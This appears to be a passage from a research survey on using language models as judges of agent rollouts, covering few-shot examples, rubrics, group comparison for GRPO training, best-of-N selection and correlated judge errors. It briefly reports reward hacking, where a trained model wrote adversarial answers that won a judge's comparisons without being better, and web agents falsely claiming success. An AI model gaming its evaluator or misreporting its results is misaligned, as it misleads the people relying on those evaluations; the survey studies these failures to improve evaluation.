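The choice of examples matters as well as their balance. With a single example in the prompt, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% over five random draws. The best draw raised measured accuracy by 16 points, but the mean gain was 5.9 points and was not statistically significant. The model answering the questions also saw these examples, so the range isn't due to the judge alone. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts and averaging over at least four draws. Balancing doesn't make the judge reliable on individual answers, though. Its chance-corrected agreement with people was between 0.17 and 0.36 across the experiments, compared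 with 0.69 between two human annotators.

### Why examples may fail

Examples that omit reasoning can lead a model to reason less. In *MedUPS* (2026), which concerns medical diagnosis rather than judging, five examples that showed answers without reasoning lowered the accuracy of every open model and both versions of a frontier model. The models probably copied the short format, since accuracy fell most for those that had reasoned most without examples. A judge whose examples contain only scores might do the same. That would be a reason to include written evaluations, as Song and colleagues do, preferably ones written by people.

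A judge may also keep applying the standard it learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 judges with altered definitions of which requests to a chatbot are unsafe. On a multilingual dataset, following the new definitions would have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. They adapted more than twice as well when the prompt called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". This experiment used definitions rather than scored examples, but judges could similarly fail to adapt to a few examples that contradict their training.

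### Turning examples into criteria

A model can also infer criteria from the scored examples, and these criteria then replace the examples in the judge's prompt. Criteria are shorter than the examples, and people can read and correct them. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) does this without training. For each pair of answers with a known preference, a model proposes criteria that explain the choice, checks whether applying them selects the preferred answer, and revises them if it doesn't. The method then reduces the collected criteria to a small core set that covers as much as possible.

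Drawing criteria from chosen and rejected answers is also in-context aggregation. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that these criteria can reflect accidental features of the answers. For instance, if the chosen answers happen to be longer, the criteria may reward length.

The choice of examples also matters. In *RubricRAG* (2026), examples helped when they were relevant to the question. A model read human-written criteria for similar questions, then wrote criteria for a new one. Scores based on the model's criteria tracked scores based on human-written criteria more closely than when the model saw no examples or a standard few-shot prompt. Those two baselines performed about equally well.

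The largest improvement came from studying where a judge and people disagreed. The judge in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compares possible interventions by an AI that facilitates group discussions. With the first set of criteria, its chance-corrected agreement with people was only 0.29. The disagreements showed that people considered the state of the conversation before judging any intervention. The revised criteria therefore require the judge to first classify the conversation, for example as productive, confused or stalled, and quote evidence. Agreement rose to 0.70, but this was measured on just 50 decisions, which also seem to have guided the revision, so agreement on new conversations may be lower.

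*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) guards against this by checking results on validation data and stopping the revisions early if necessary. It also compares the judge's reasons with those people give when both reject an output, which can reveal that the judge reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

All of these revisions depend on human judgements, but Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried revising criteria without them. Five judges scored a set of outputs, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. About half of the rewritten criteria came with examples that the judges had unanimously passed or unanimously failed. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 from 0.577, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with human experts did not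 measurably change (−0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

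## Does reading several rollouts together improve the evaluation?

A judge that scores rollouts one at a time must apply the same standard in every prompt. If it reads several rollouts of the same task in one prompt, it can compare them instead. Some training methods for agents already rely on such comparisons, and researchers have begun to test whether comparing rollouts makes the judgements more accurate.

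### Why comparison might help

The points where rollouts of the same task diverge can reveal which steps mattered. Suppose two rollouts of the customer-service agent are nearly identical until one modifies the order too early and fails, while the other succeeds. A judge given both rollouts can start from the point where they diverge, whereas a judge given only the failed one has to recognise the mistake without a comparison.

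With one success and one failure, every difference between the rollouts lines up with the outcome, including the irrelevant ones. Larger groups rule out most of these coincidences. If the agent makes an irrelevant choice by coin toss in each rollout, that choice has a 1 in 128 chance of perfectly separating five successes from three failures. But long rollouts contain many choices, and with 20 such choices, there is about a 15% chance that at least one separates them perfectly.

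A second argument is that relative quality is easier to judge than absolute quality, because the judge doesn't have to decide what a score of 7 means. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pairwise comparison when relative differences matter more than absolute scores. GRPO training is one such case.

### What GRPO needs from a judge

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has an agent attempt each task several times. It then gives each rollout an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than the rest of its group:

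$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the return of rollout $i$, and $n$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Training raises the probability of actions in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for actions in rollouts with a negative advantage. In a group with five successes and three failures, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each success gets an advantage of 0.77 and each failure gets −1.29. A lone success among eight rollouts would get 2.65.

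If a judge supplies the returns, this formula cancels some of the judge's errors. A judge that is two points too generous to every rollout in the group produces the same advantages as an accurate one. But if the judge gives every rollout the same score, the group provides no training signal. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly proves that when a reward combines a judge's score with a test of whether the solution works, judge scores that barely vary within a group add almost no information about which reasoning was better.

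Another problem is that the division magnifies small differences between scores. Two rollouts scored 0.80 and 0.81 get advantages of −1 and 1, as if the scores had been 0 and 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that this becomes serious as an agent improves and its scores cluster, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. In a group they examined, repeated scores for the same rollout varied about as much as the scores of different rollouts, so GRPO would be training the agent largely on noise.

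### Scoring a whole group in one prompt

The RULER reward, developed by the company OpenPipe, applies comparison directly to GRPO. OpenPipe's *RULER*, the documentation page, describes these steps:

1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task. OpenPipe recommends four to eight.
2. The software removes repeated copies of any opening text that the rollouts share, such as the agent's instructions.
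3. A judge reads all the rollouts in one prompt and gives each a score from 0 to 1, with an explanation, for how well it achieved the goal.
4. GRPO uses these scores as the returns.

The judge infers the goal from the agent's instructions, so nobody has to label data or write a reward function. Co-founder Kyle Corbitt said in *Show HN* that ranking rollouts against each other avoids the calibration problems of most judges.

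The spacing between scores matters to GRPO as well as the ranking, although OpenPipe also argues that only the ranking matters. In OpenPipe's toy example, a judge gives three jokes 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which become advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the second joke had scored 0.8, the ranking would be the same, but the advantages would be 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40. Training would then favour the second joke instead of treating it as neutral.

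OpenPipe reports that agents trained with the RULER reward did slightly better than agents trained with hand-written reward functions in three out of four tasks. This is good evidence that the method is practical. But the comparison doesn't include the same judge scoring each rollout separately, so it can't show whether reading them together helped.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, tested a RULER-style reward independently, as a baseline for their own method. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,000 maths problems, with six rollouts per problem and GPT-5 mini as the judge. These are the average scores on five maths benchmarks:

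| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO (correct answer and format) | 49.5% |
| RULER-style scores from GPT-5 mini | 51.8% |
| RoAR, the method of Son and colleagues | 55.5% |

RoAR adds a bonus for correct rollouts whose reasoning resembles that of the other rollouts in the group. It computes resemblance from shared words and numerical representations of the text, so it needs no judge. The RoAR run took 11 hours and 16 minutes, while the run with the judge took 21 hours and 58 minutes and cost $42.97 in judge fees.

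The 2.3-point gain from the judge is probably not meaningful. When Son and colleagues repeated ordinary GRPO with three random seeds, it averaged 51.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The single run with the judge is therefore about as good as a typical run without it. The scores also weight five benchmarks equally, despite their very different sizes. The model trained with the judge gained on the three smallest (30, 40 and 272 problems) and lost on the two largest (500 and 675). Across all 1,517 problems, it solved about ten fewer than ordinary GRPO. It is hard for a judge to add much in maths, though, because software can already check every answer.

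### One at a time, in pairs or in lists

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) contains the most direct comparison of formats. Its rollouts come from LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent has to land a spacecraft on a pad. The test uses 279 situations with about seven continuations each, all described in words. Two Gemini models either scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions from one situation, or compared two of them. A judgement was correct if it put the continuation with the higher return first, and ties counted as half correct:

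| Format | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score each separately | 57.1% | 55.3% |
| Rank the group | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Compare two | 65.2% | 66.0% |

Comparing rollouts was 7 to 10 points better than scoring them separately, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero for both models. Ranking a list did about as well as comparing pairs and takes only one prompt per group.

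Most of the advantage seems to come from avoiding ties. Flash scored about half of the 2,046 descriptions 0 or 9, so 50% of its pairs were tied. If ties count as half correct, Flash was right on about 61% of the pairs it separated. The same calculation for Flash-Lite gives about 63%, close to its 64.3% for ranking. A more finely graded score might therefore recover some of the difference. However, the separated pairs may have been easier than average, so this calculation could understate the benefit of comparison.

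The low overall accuracy also partly reflects the simulation's reward. In many rollouts that ran out of time, the lander was already standing still on both legs but got no landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. The goal was to come to rest on the pad, so the judges couldn't tell from it that firing the engines would prevent the bonus. Both judges were almost perfect at ranking pairs in which only one lander crashed, but every format was close to chance when two continuations had nearly equal returns, so comparison doesn't help the judges detect small differences.

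#### Training with comparisons

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) tested two evaluation formats by training agents to use tools safely. In one, GPT-4o compared all six pairs of the agent's four rollouts for each task, and a rollout earned 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie. In the other, GPT-4o labelled each rollout separately as appropriate or inappropriate.

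The agent trained on comparisons refused 87% of harmful tasks, compared with 79% for the agent trained on labels. Attacks hidden in tool results succeeded 33% of the time against the agent trained on comparisons and 44% of the time against the one trained on labels. But each figure comes from one training run. When Agarwal and colleagues ran the training with comparisons six more times, the refusal rate ranged from 75% to 94%, so the difference in refusals could be due to chance. The difference in attacks through tool results falls outside the 95% confidence interval from the repeated runs.

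In this experiment, the score also has seven levels while the label has only two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, varied the number of levels without adding any comparison between answers. Judges assessed answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, either with a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or with a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and led to better models after training in 10 of 16 comparisons. Finer scores may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of comparing answers.

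The largest reported gain has a similar complication. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained travel-planning agents on rankings from tournaments between rollouts. The agents' plans beat a reference plan 41.8% of the time. With GRPO on separate scores, the figure was 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. However, the tournament judge read the reasoning, tool calls and final answer, while the separate scores were for the answer only. On research tasks, the agent trained on separate scores produced a valid answer 17% of the time, compared with 99% for the agent trained on rankings, so much of the difference there was in whether the agent finished the task.

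A further experiment in the same paper is more informative about comparison itself, because the different tournaments use the same kind of judge. With eight rollouts per group, the results on travel planning were:

| How the rollouts were ranked | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each against one reference rollout | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random starting order | 14 | 30.2% |
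| Single elimination, seeded by the reference comparisons | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every rollout against every other | 28 | 32.9% |

More direct comparison between rollouts appears to help, although some of the gain may come just from averaging over more judgements. The seeded tournament does nearly as well as the full set of comparisons with half the compute. It pairs the strongest rollouts with the weakest in the first round, so that good rollouts aren't compared with each other until later.

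Pairwise judging becomes slow as the number of rollouts grows, because $n$ rollouts form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a judge that scored each rollout separately, on the same hardware. Judging all the rollouts in one list avoids the pairwise comparisons, but they all have to fit into one prompt.

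### Choosing the best rollout

Selecting one rollout from a group tests a judge more directly than training an agent on the judge's scores, because the result doesn't depend on how the agent learns. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. They ran an agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, and had a judge pick the rollout to submit.

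Their judge reads "behaviour narratives". For each step, a model receives the screenshots before and after the action and describes what changed. The judge then gets the narratives of all ten rollouts in a single multiple-choice question. For separate scoring, the researchers adapted an existing system called WebJudge to rate each rollout from 1 to 5 and submitted the one with the highest rating. These are the success rates with GPT-5 Mini as the agent:

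| Selection from ten rollouts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (average rollout) | 49.8% |
| Separate ratings (WebJudge) | 50.4% |
| Compared together, short summary of each rollout | 55.0% |
| Compared together, screenshots only | 56.0% |
| Compared together, caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Compared together, behaviour narratives | 60.2% |

Rating rollouts separately was barely better than picking one at random, while every form of comparison gained at least five points. WebJudge is a different system with different prompts, so comparison may not explain the whole difference. Ratings from 1 to 5 also produce many ties among ten rollouts, which the researchers broke at random. Still, the effect is large for agent rollouts and agrees with the LunarLander results.

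How the rollouts were described also mattered. Summaries of three to six sentences did slightly worse than raw screenshots and five points worse than the narratives. A rollout can fail because a click on "Save" didn't register, and a short summary may repeat the agent's belief that it saved the file.

With ten GPT-5 rollouts per task, 159 tasks had both successful and failed rollouts, so the judge's choice could affect the outcome. It picked a successful rollout on 78.4% of these tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues checked its apparent mistakes by hand and found that the benchmark's scripts had rejected many valid solutions. Counting those as correct raised the figure to 92.8%, which is probably an overestimate because they rechecked only the cases that counted against the judge.

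Of the 12 remaining mistakes, eight came from errors in the narratives, such as a missed minus sign. In the other four, the agent had a coding assistant make the changes, then overwrote them by clicking around in the application. The judge preferred the long, detailed narratives of these failed rollouts to the very short narrative of a rollout that left everything to the assistant.

#### Choosing the most consistent answer

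A judge can also compare candidates for agreement rather than quality. In self-consistency, an older method, a program extracts the final answer from each attempt and takes a majority vote. Voting doesn't work for summaries or other free text, because the answers rarely match exactly. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, therefore put all the candidates into one prompt and ask the model to select the most consistent one.

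On maths, where both methods work, they scored nearly the same. With eight candidates from Google's PaLM 2-L, the prompted method got 90.2% on GSM8K and the majority vote 90.4%, compared with 82.9% for a random candidate. On competition problems, the prompted method got 37.4% and the vote 37.9%. The prompted choice matched the vote more often than either method was correct, so recognising agreement was easier for the model than solving the problems.

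With 16 candidates, however, the prompted method was less accurate on GSM8K, and its choices matched the vote less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting caused this, which fits the errors that later models make on Oolong. When a program can extract the answers, it can count any number of them without such errors.

On free text, where an exact vote isn't possible, the prompted method raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 62.1% for a single answer to 67.7%. Asking the model to pick the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised word overlap with reference summaries by about two more points, which suggests that agreement isn't always the best criterion.

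Later work raises some doubts about the method. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) criticises the delay added by the extra prompt and the possible bias of the judge. In examples from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), a model compares maths answers step by step, but when choosing between programs it names the most consistent one without working through the candidates.

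### Order and neighbouring candidates

When candidates share a prompt, their order can affect the judgement. In the LunarLander test, the judges ranked each group twice, with the candidates presented in a different order each time. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.87 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.74 for Flash-Lite. Chen and colleagues shuffled their eight candidates into five random orders and found that accuracy on GSM8K varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Accuracy can stay the same while individual choices change, so the order may still have affected which candidates the model chose.

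Researchers deal with order in several ways:

- Zhang, Chen and colleagues run every comparison in both orders and add the scores.
- Agarwal and colleagues run each comparison once in a random order, which is cheaper. They still measured a position bias in their judge and warn that the agent inherits the judge's preferences.
- *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents, gives the judge a separate review of each rollout along with the rollouts themselves. This is meant to tie the comparison to the same evidence for both agents.

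Randomising the order doesn't remove a preference for the first position, but it stops the preference from consistently favouring one kind of rollout. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* trained LunarLander agents on comparisons with deliberate errors. The final return was 262 with correct comparisons, 250 when a preference for one position made about a quarter of them wrong, and 70 when the same share of errors fell on pairs at random. A version with a trained critic was barely affected by either kind of error. Position bias therefore seems manageable in training, provided that the order is random.

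A rollout's score may also depend on the other rollouts in its group. A mediocre rollout could score higher next to two bad ones than next to two good ones. None of these experiments isolates this effect, which would require scoring the same rollout in several groups. OpenPipe warns that very large groups can confuse the judge, but it also suggests trying a larger group when rankings are inconsistent.

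Within one group, this kind of contrast does little harm, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores. But it makes scores from different groups hard to compare. An agent could improve throughout training while its average RULER score stays at 0.5, because each rollout is scored against others that have also improved.

A ranking doesn't show how well the rollouts did overall. With eight rollouts, the ranking method in *ArenaRL* always assigns advantages from 1.53 down to −1.53, even if all eight failed in the same way. GRPO with known outcomes would get no training signal from such a group, while the ranking method rewards whichever failure the judge preferred. This can be useful if some failures came closer to success, but the LunarLander judges were near chance on pairs that were nearly equal.

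### Comparison that produces a written lesson

So far, the comparison has ended in a score or a choice. Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, replaced the numerical advantage with text. Training-Free GRPO leaves the agent's weights alone and builds up a library of written lessons, which goes into the agent's prompt. Each round works like this:

1. The agent attempts each problem several times (five in the main experiment), with the current library in its prompt.
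2. A program checks the final answers and gives each rollout a reward.
3. The same model summarises each rollout separately.
4. If the group contains both successes and failures, the model compares the summaries, explains why some attempts did better, and extracts a short lesson.
5. After all the problems, the model edits the library. It can add a lesson, delete one, revise one, or leave the library as it is.

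Step 4, in-context aggregation, is meant to compare rollouts. It skips groups in which every rollout got the same reward, just as ordinary GRPO would give those groups an advantage of zero.

The Youtu-Agent Team ran three rounds on 100 maths problems, at a cost of about $18. The agent was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus with a tool for running code. They then tested it on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each problem:

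| Lessons in the prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Written by the model without any attempts | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Learned from one rollout per problem | 80.4% | 69.3% |
| Learned from groups, without correct answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| Full method | 82.7% | 73.3% |

The full method gained 2.7 points on AIME 2024 and 5.4 on AIME 2025. Generic advice had no benefit, so the lessons must contain something from the rollouts. With 30 problems per competition and 960 attempts in total, each score has a standard error of at most about 1.5 points. The gain on AIME 2025 is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise, while the gain on AIME 2024 could be. This doesn't account for how much the lessons might differ if someone repeated the learning.

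With one rollout per problem, most of the gain disappeared. The Youtu-Agent Team take this as evidence that comparison within a group is necessary. But the single-rollout version also learned from a fifth as many rollouts, and it couldn't identify the problems that the agent solves only some of the time, which may be the most instructive. A better control would collect the same five rollouts per problem, have the model extract a lesson from each separately, and then merge the lessons.

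The version without correct answers is a better test of evaluation, because the model had to work out which attempts were better, for instance by finding the most common answer. The gains shrank to 0.7 and 1.0 points. The model therefore seems to be much better at explaining a difference in outcomes when given the correct answers than at discovering the difference without them.

The lessons also helped on web searches, where DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus rose from 63.2% to 67.8% on the WebWalkerQA benchmark. On a subset of the questions, however, the weaker model QwQ-32B fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. The Youtu-Agent Team also tested DeepSeek on this subset, where it rose from 66.7% to 68.6%. These percentages fit a subset of 51 questions, which would mean that QwQ-32B lost one question and DeepSeek gained one. Changes of one question are far too small to show that the method needs a strong model. On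 AIME, Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and 5.9 points from a much lower starting level.

*Let the Agent Search* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for questions about dated events and adds a check on the model's judgement. The model ranks only successful rollouts, by how instructive they would be as examples. A shortlisted example enters the library only if it improves the agent's results on separate validation questions more than the other candidates do. A mistaken ranking can therefore waste a place on the shortlist, but it can't easily put a harmful example into the final prompt.

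### When training results and judging accuracy diverge

Most of this evidence comes from agents that performed better after a judge compared their rollouts. An agent's later performance also depends on how much the scores vary, which cases come up during training, and whether the agent finds ways to raise its scores without doing the task better.

Zhang, Li and colleagues checked judges' verdicts against the majority vote of three stronger models and separately tested the models trained on those verdicts. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but the models trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings were more repeatable and distinguished between more of the answers, which apparently made up for their lower accuracy.

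A judge that compares landings accurately before training can still fail to train an agent. In a second LunarLander experiment, *Ordinal Credit Assignment* added the requirement to land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge picked the left landing over the right one in 98% of pairs. But all five agents trained with it crashed in every episode. Early in training, nearly every pair consisted of two crashes, and the descriptions didn't include the speed of impact, so the judge couldn't recognise a near-landing. With better descriptions, the agents learned to favour the left side, but landed only 27% of the time, compared with 92% when exact comparisons replaced the judge's.

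High scores after training can also come from exploiting the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a model trained with a pairwise judge did very well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that also uses a language model as its judge. The model had learned to write adversarial answers that won comparisons without being better.

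## Is it better to judge rollouts separately and combine the results by computation?

Instead of asking a model to read eight rollouts and report how many succeeded, a program can ask about each rollout in its own prompt and do the counting itself. For the customer-service agent, this would work as follows:

1. Give the judge one rollout, along with the task and the shop's rules.
2. Ask whether the agent succeeded, and record a 1 or a 0.
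3. Repeat this for the other seven rollouts.
4. Have the program take the mean.

Judging rollouts separately and combining the results by computation removes the counting errors that models make on Oolong, and the order of the rollouts no longer matters. The method works for any number of rollouts, as long as each one fits in the context window, and anyone who doubts the total can look up the individual verdicts. However, the judge can't compare rollouts, and comparing them helped it on computer tasks and simulated landings. Any mistakes the judge makes on single rollouts also carry over into the mean.

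### How accurate is a single verdict?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 rollouts from web agents doing tasks such as shopping online, posting on forums and updating records in business software. Experts labelled each rollout as a success or a failure. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

Lù and colleagues then compared the verdicts of 12 judges with these labels. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of successes a judge reports for each real one, which is what matters for a count:

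| Judge | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the text of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 110 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the text of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav, an earlier method that summarises each step | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |
| The benchmarks' own rules (no model) | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |

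No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the successes each one reported were failures. The judges also missed some real successes, which partly offset these errors and made their total success counts more accurate than their precision suggests. The rules, which are conventional software checks, undercounted successes. One of them required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

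Other judges are too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test on 292 of these rollouts, 32% of them successful. The prompted language models had a precision of 77% to 89% but a recall of 35% to 65%. Even the most favourable combination of these figures would give an estimated success rate of 27%, below the true 32%. Kev-4B, a small specialised decision model, had a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%, which would give an overestimate of 43%.

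The judges may have been strict partly because they lacked evidence. They had no screenshots, and the prompt cut off the agent's reasoning at 400 characters per step and the final page at 12,000 characters. Each judge also gave a probability of success, which counted as a "yes" at 0.5 or above, so the judges would have accepted more rollouts with a lower threshold.

The best results are for agents that operate phones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 rollouts. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. For comparison, pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

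Gemini 3 Flash, given the list of actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the rollout, was the most accurate judge and one of the simplest. With only the final screenshot, the same method was right 80.5% to 85.5% of the time across the four models tested, so most but not all of the evidence is in the final state. More elaborate methods didn't consistently help. WebJudge, which did little better than chance at picking the best of ten computer-use rollouts, scored 3.1 points lower than the simple judge and used 20 times as many tokens.

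Whether 91% accuracy is enough depends on the number of rollouts. If the judge is right 91% of the time about successes and failures alike, a true success rate of 0.625 produces an average estimate of 0.60. With eight rollouts, this bias of about 0.02 is much smaller than the standard error of 0.17. With 800 rollouts, the standard error falls to about 0.017, which is smaller than the bias.

All of these figures are about success, and judges can be much worse at other questions. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the prompted models detected repetitive loops well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84% to 90%. On unintended side effects, such as buying something the user didn't ask for, their F1 was only 27% to 34%. Side effects are rare, so a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases. In the original test by Lù and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's precision on side effects was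 about 7%, so a program that added up such verdicts would mostly be counting false alarms.

### Comparing agents and correcting the count

A judge that is too generous could still rank agents correctly, if it were equally generous to all of them. The judge in *AgentRewardBench* wasn't. These are the success rates of four agents on WebArena, one of the five sets of web tasks:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | The benchmark's rules |
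|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and the others by 5 to 9, which put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. Its lead was narrow (the percentages fit 41 and 39 successes out of 78), but the experts had GPT-4o ahead by nine points. The rules made the same mistake, so a judge and a conventional check can agree and both be wrong.

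Lù and colleagues compare judges mainly by precision because they plan for the judgments to be used in training, where labelling a failure as a success teaches the agent a mistake. Precision seems to be the wrong criterion for ranking agents. Wang and colleagues found that a judge's overall accuracy was associated with how well it ranked phone agents, but its precision wasn't. A very strict judge can have excellent precision and still miss most of a good agent's successes.

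If the judge's error rates are known, a program can correct the count. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which is about agents that carry out transactions for customers, recommends this over merely publishing the error rates next to the result. It uses the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

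Here $q$ is the share of rollouts that the judge accepts, $a$ is the share of real successes it accepts (the recall), and $b$ is the share of real failures it rejects. Suppose the true success rate is 0.625, and the judge wrongly rejects 20% of successes and wrongly accepts 20% of failures. Then $q$ is 0.575 on average, and the correction recovers the true rate, (0.575 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.625.

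The correction removes bias but magnifies noise. Dividing by 0.6 raises the standard error for eight rollouts from 0.17 to 0.29. If the judge accepted only one rollout in eight, the corrected success rate would be −0.125, which is impossible. So the method needs far more than eight rollouts. It also needs human labels to estimate $a$ and $b$, and the labeled rollouts must be similar to the ones being evaluated. In the WebArena results, for example, a correction based on the judge's verdicts on GPT-4o would still greatly overestimate Qwen2.5-VL's success rate.

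### Mistakes that repeat

Lù and colleagues also read through a GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe several common kinds:

- The judge accepted a wrong description of the screen. An agent had to open the item in the second row and second column, but opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one.
- It accepted a false report of success. An agent tried several times to apply a search filter, never managed it, and then wrote that it had.
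- It overlooked part of the instructions. An agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the shopping cart.
- It misread the agent's last action. An agent found the travel time that the user wanted, but then reported the task as impossible instead of answering.

Mistakes like these are likely to affect many rollouts of the same task, because the same model reads every rollout with the same instructions. The verdicts aren't independent, even though the prompts are separate. If an agent tends to announce success whenever it gives up, a judge that accepts the claim will be wrong each time. A judge that overlooks the shop's limit of one modification per order will probably overlook it in all eight rollouts. It might then accept the three failures along with the five successes, and the program would do the arithmetic correctly but report a success rate of 100% instead of 62.5%.

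The same problem arises when several judges, or several runs of one judge, assess a single rollout. Suppose each of $n$ judgements has an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their sum has $n$ terms of $s^2$ and $n(n-1)$ terms of $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{s^2\,\big(1+(n-1)\,r\big)}{n}$$

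With independent errors, this is the familiar $s^2/n$. Otherwise, the $n$ judgements are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Eight judgements with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 8/3.1, or about 2.6. Adding more judgements soon stops helping, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$:

| Correlation of errors | 3 judgements | 8 judgements | 100 judgements |
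|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The formula covers only the part of the error that varies. If every judge adds the same two points to a score, the mean is also two points too high, however many judges there are.

### Panels of different models

Measured correlations between judges' errors remain high even when the judges are different models, although using different models should reduce them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), which no majority vote could correct. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The judges also shared a bias toward the label "contradiction", which they wrongly chose in about half of their unanimous mistakes,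 although it was correct for only 16.5% of items.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping data, similarly found that 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula above, three judges from different families (1.8 effective votes) are worth slightly more than eight from the same family (1.7). The panel was still more accurate than any of its members.

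For numerical estimates, too, combining answers from different models works better than combining repeated answers from one model. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B estimate people's weight, the weight of small objects and the price of products from photographs. For the two weight tasks, they also sampled each model 15 times at each of five temperature settings, which control how random the answers are, to see whether repeated answers from one model could serve as a crowd.

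The extra samples brought no significant benefit. Taking the median of one answer from each model worked better. On average, the median beat 68% of individual guesses, compared with about half for a guess picked at random. The median of three answers is always one of them, so it can't be closer to the truth than the best guess for that photograph, but it avoids the outliers. This works best when the models err in opposite directions, as with one photograph in the study, where two models tended to guess too low and the third too high.

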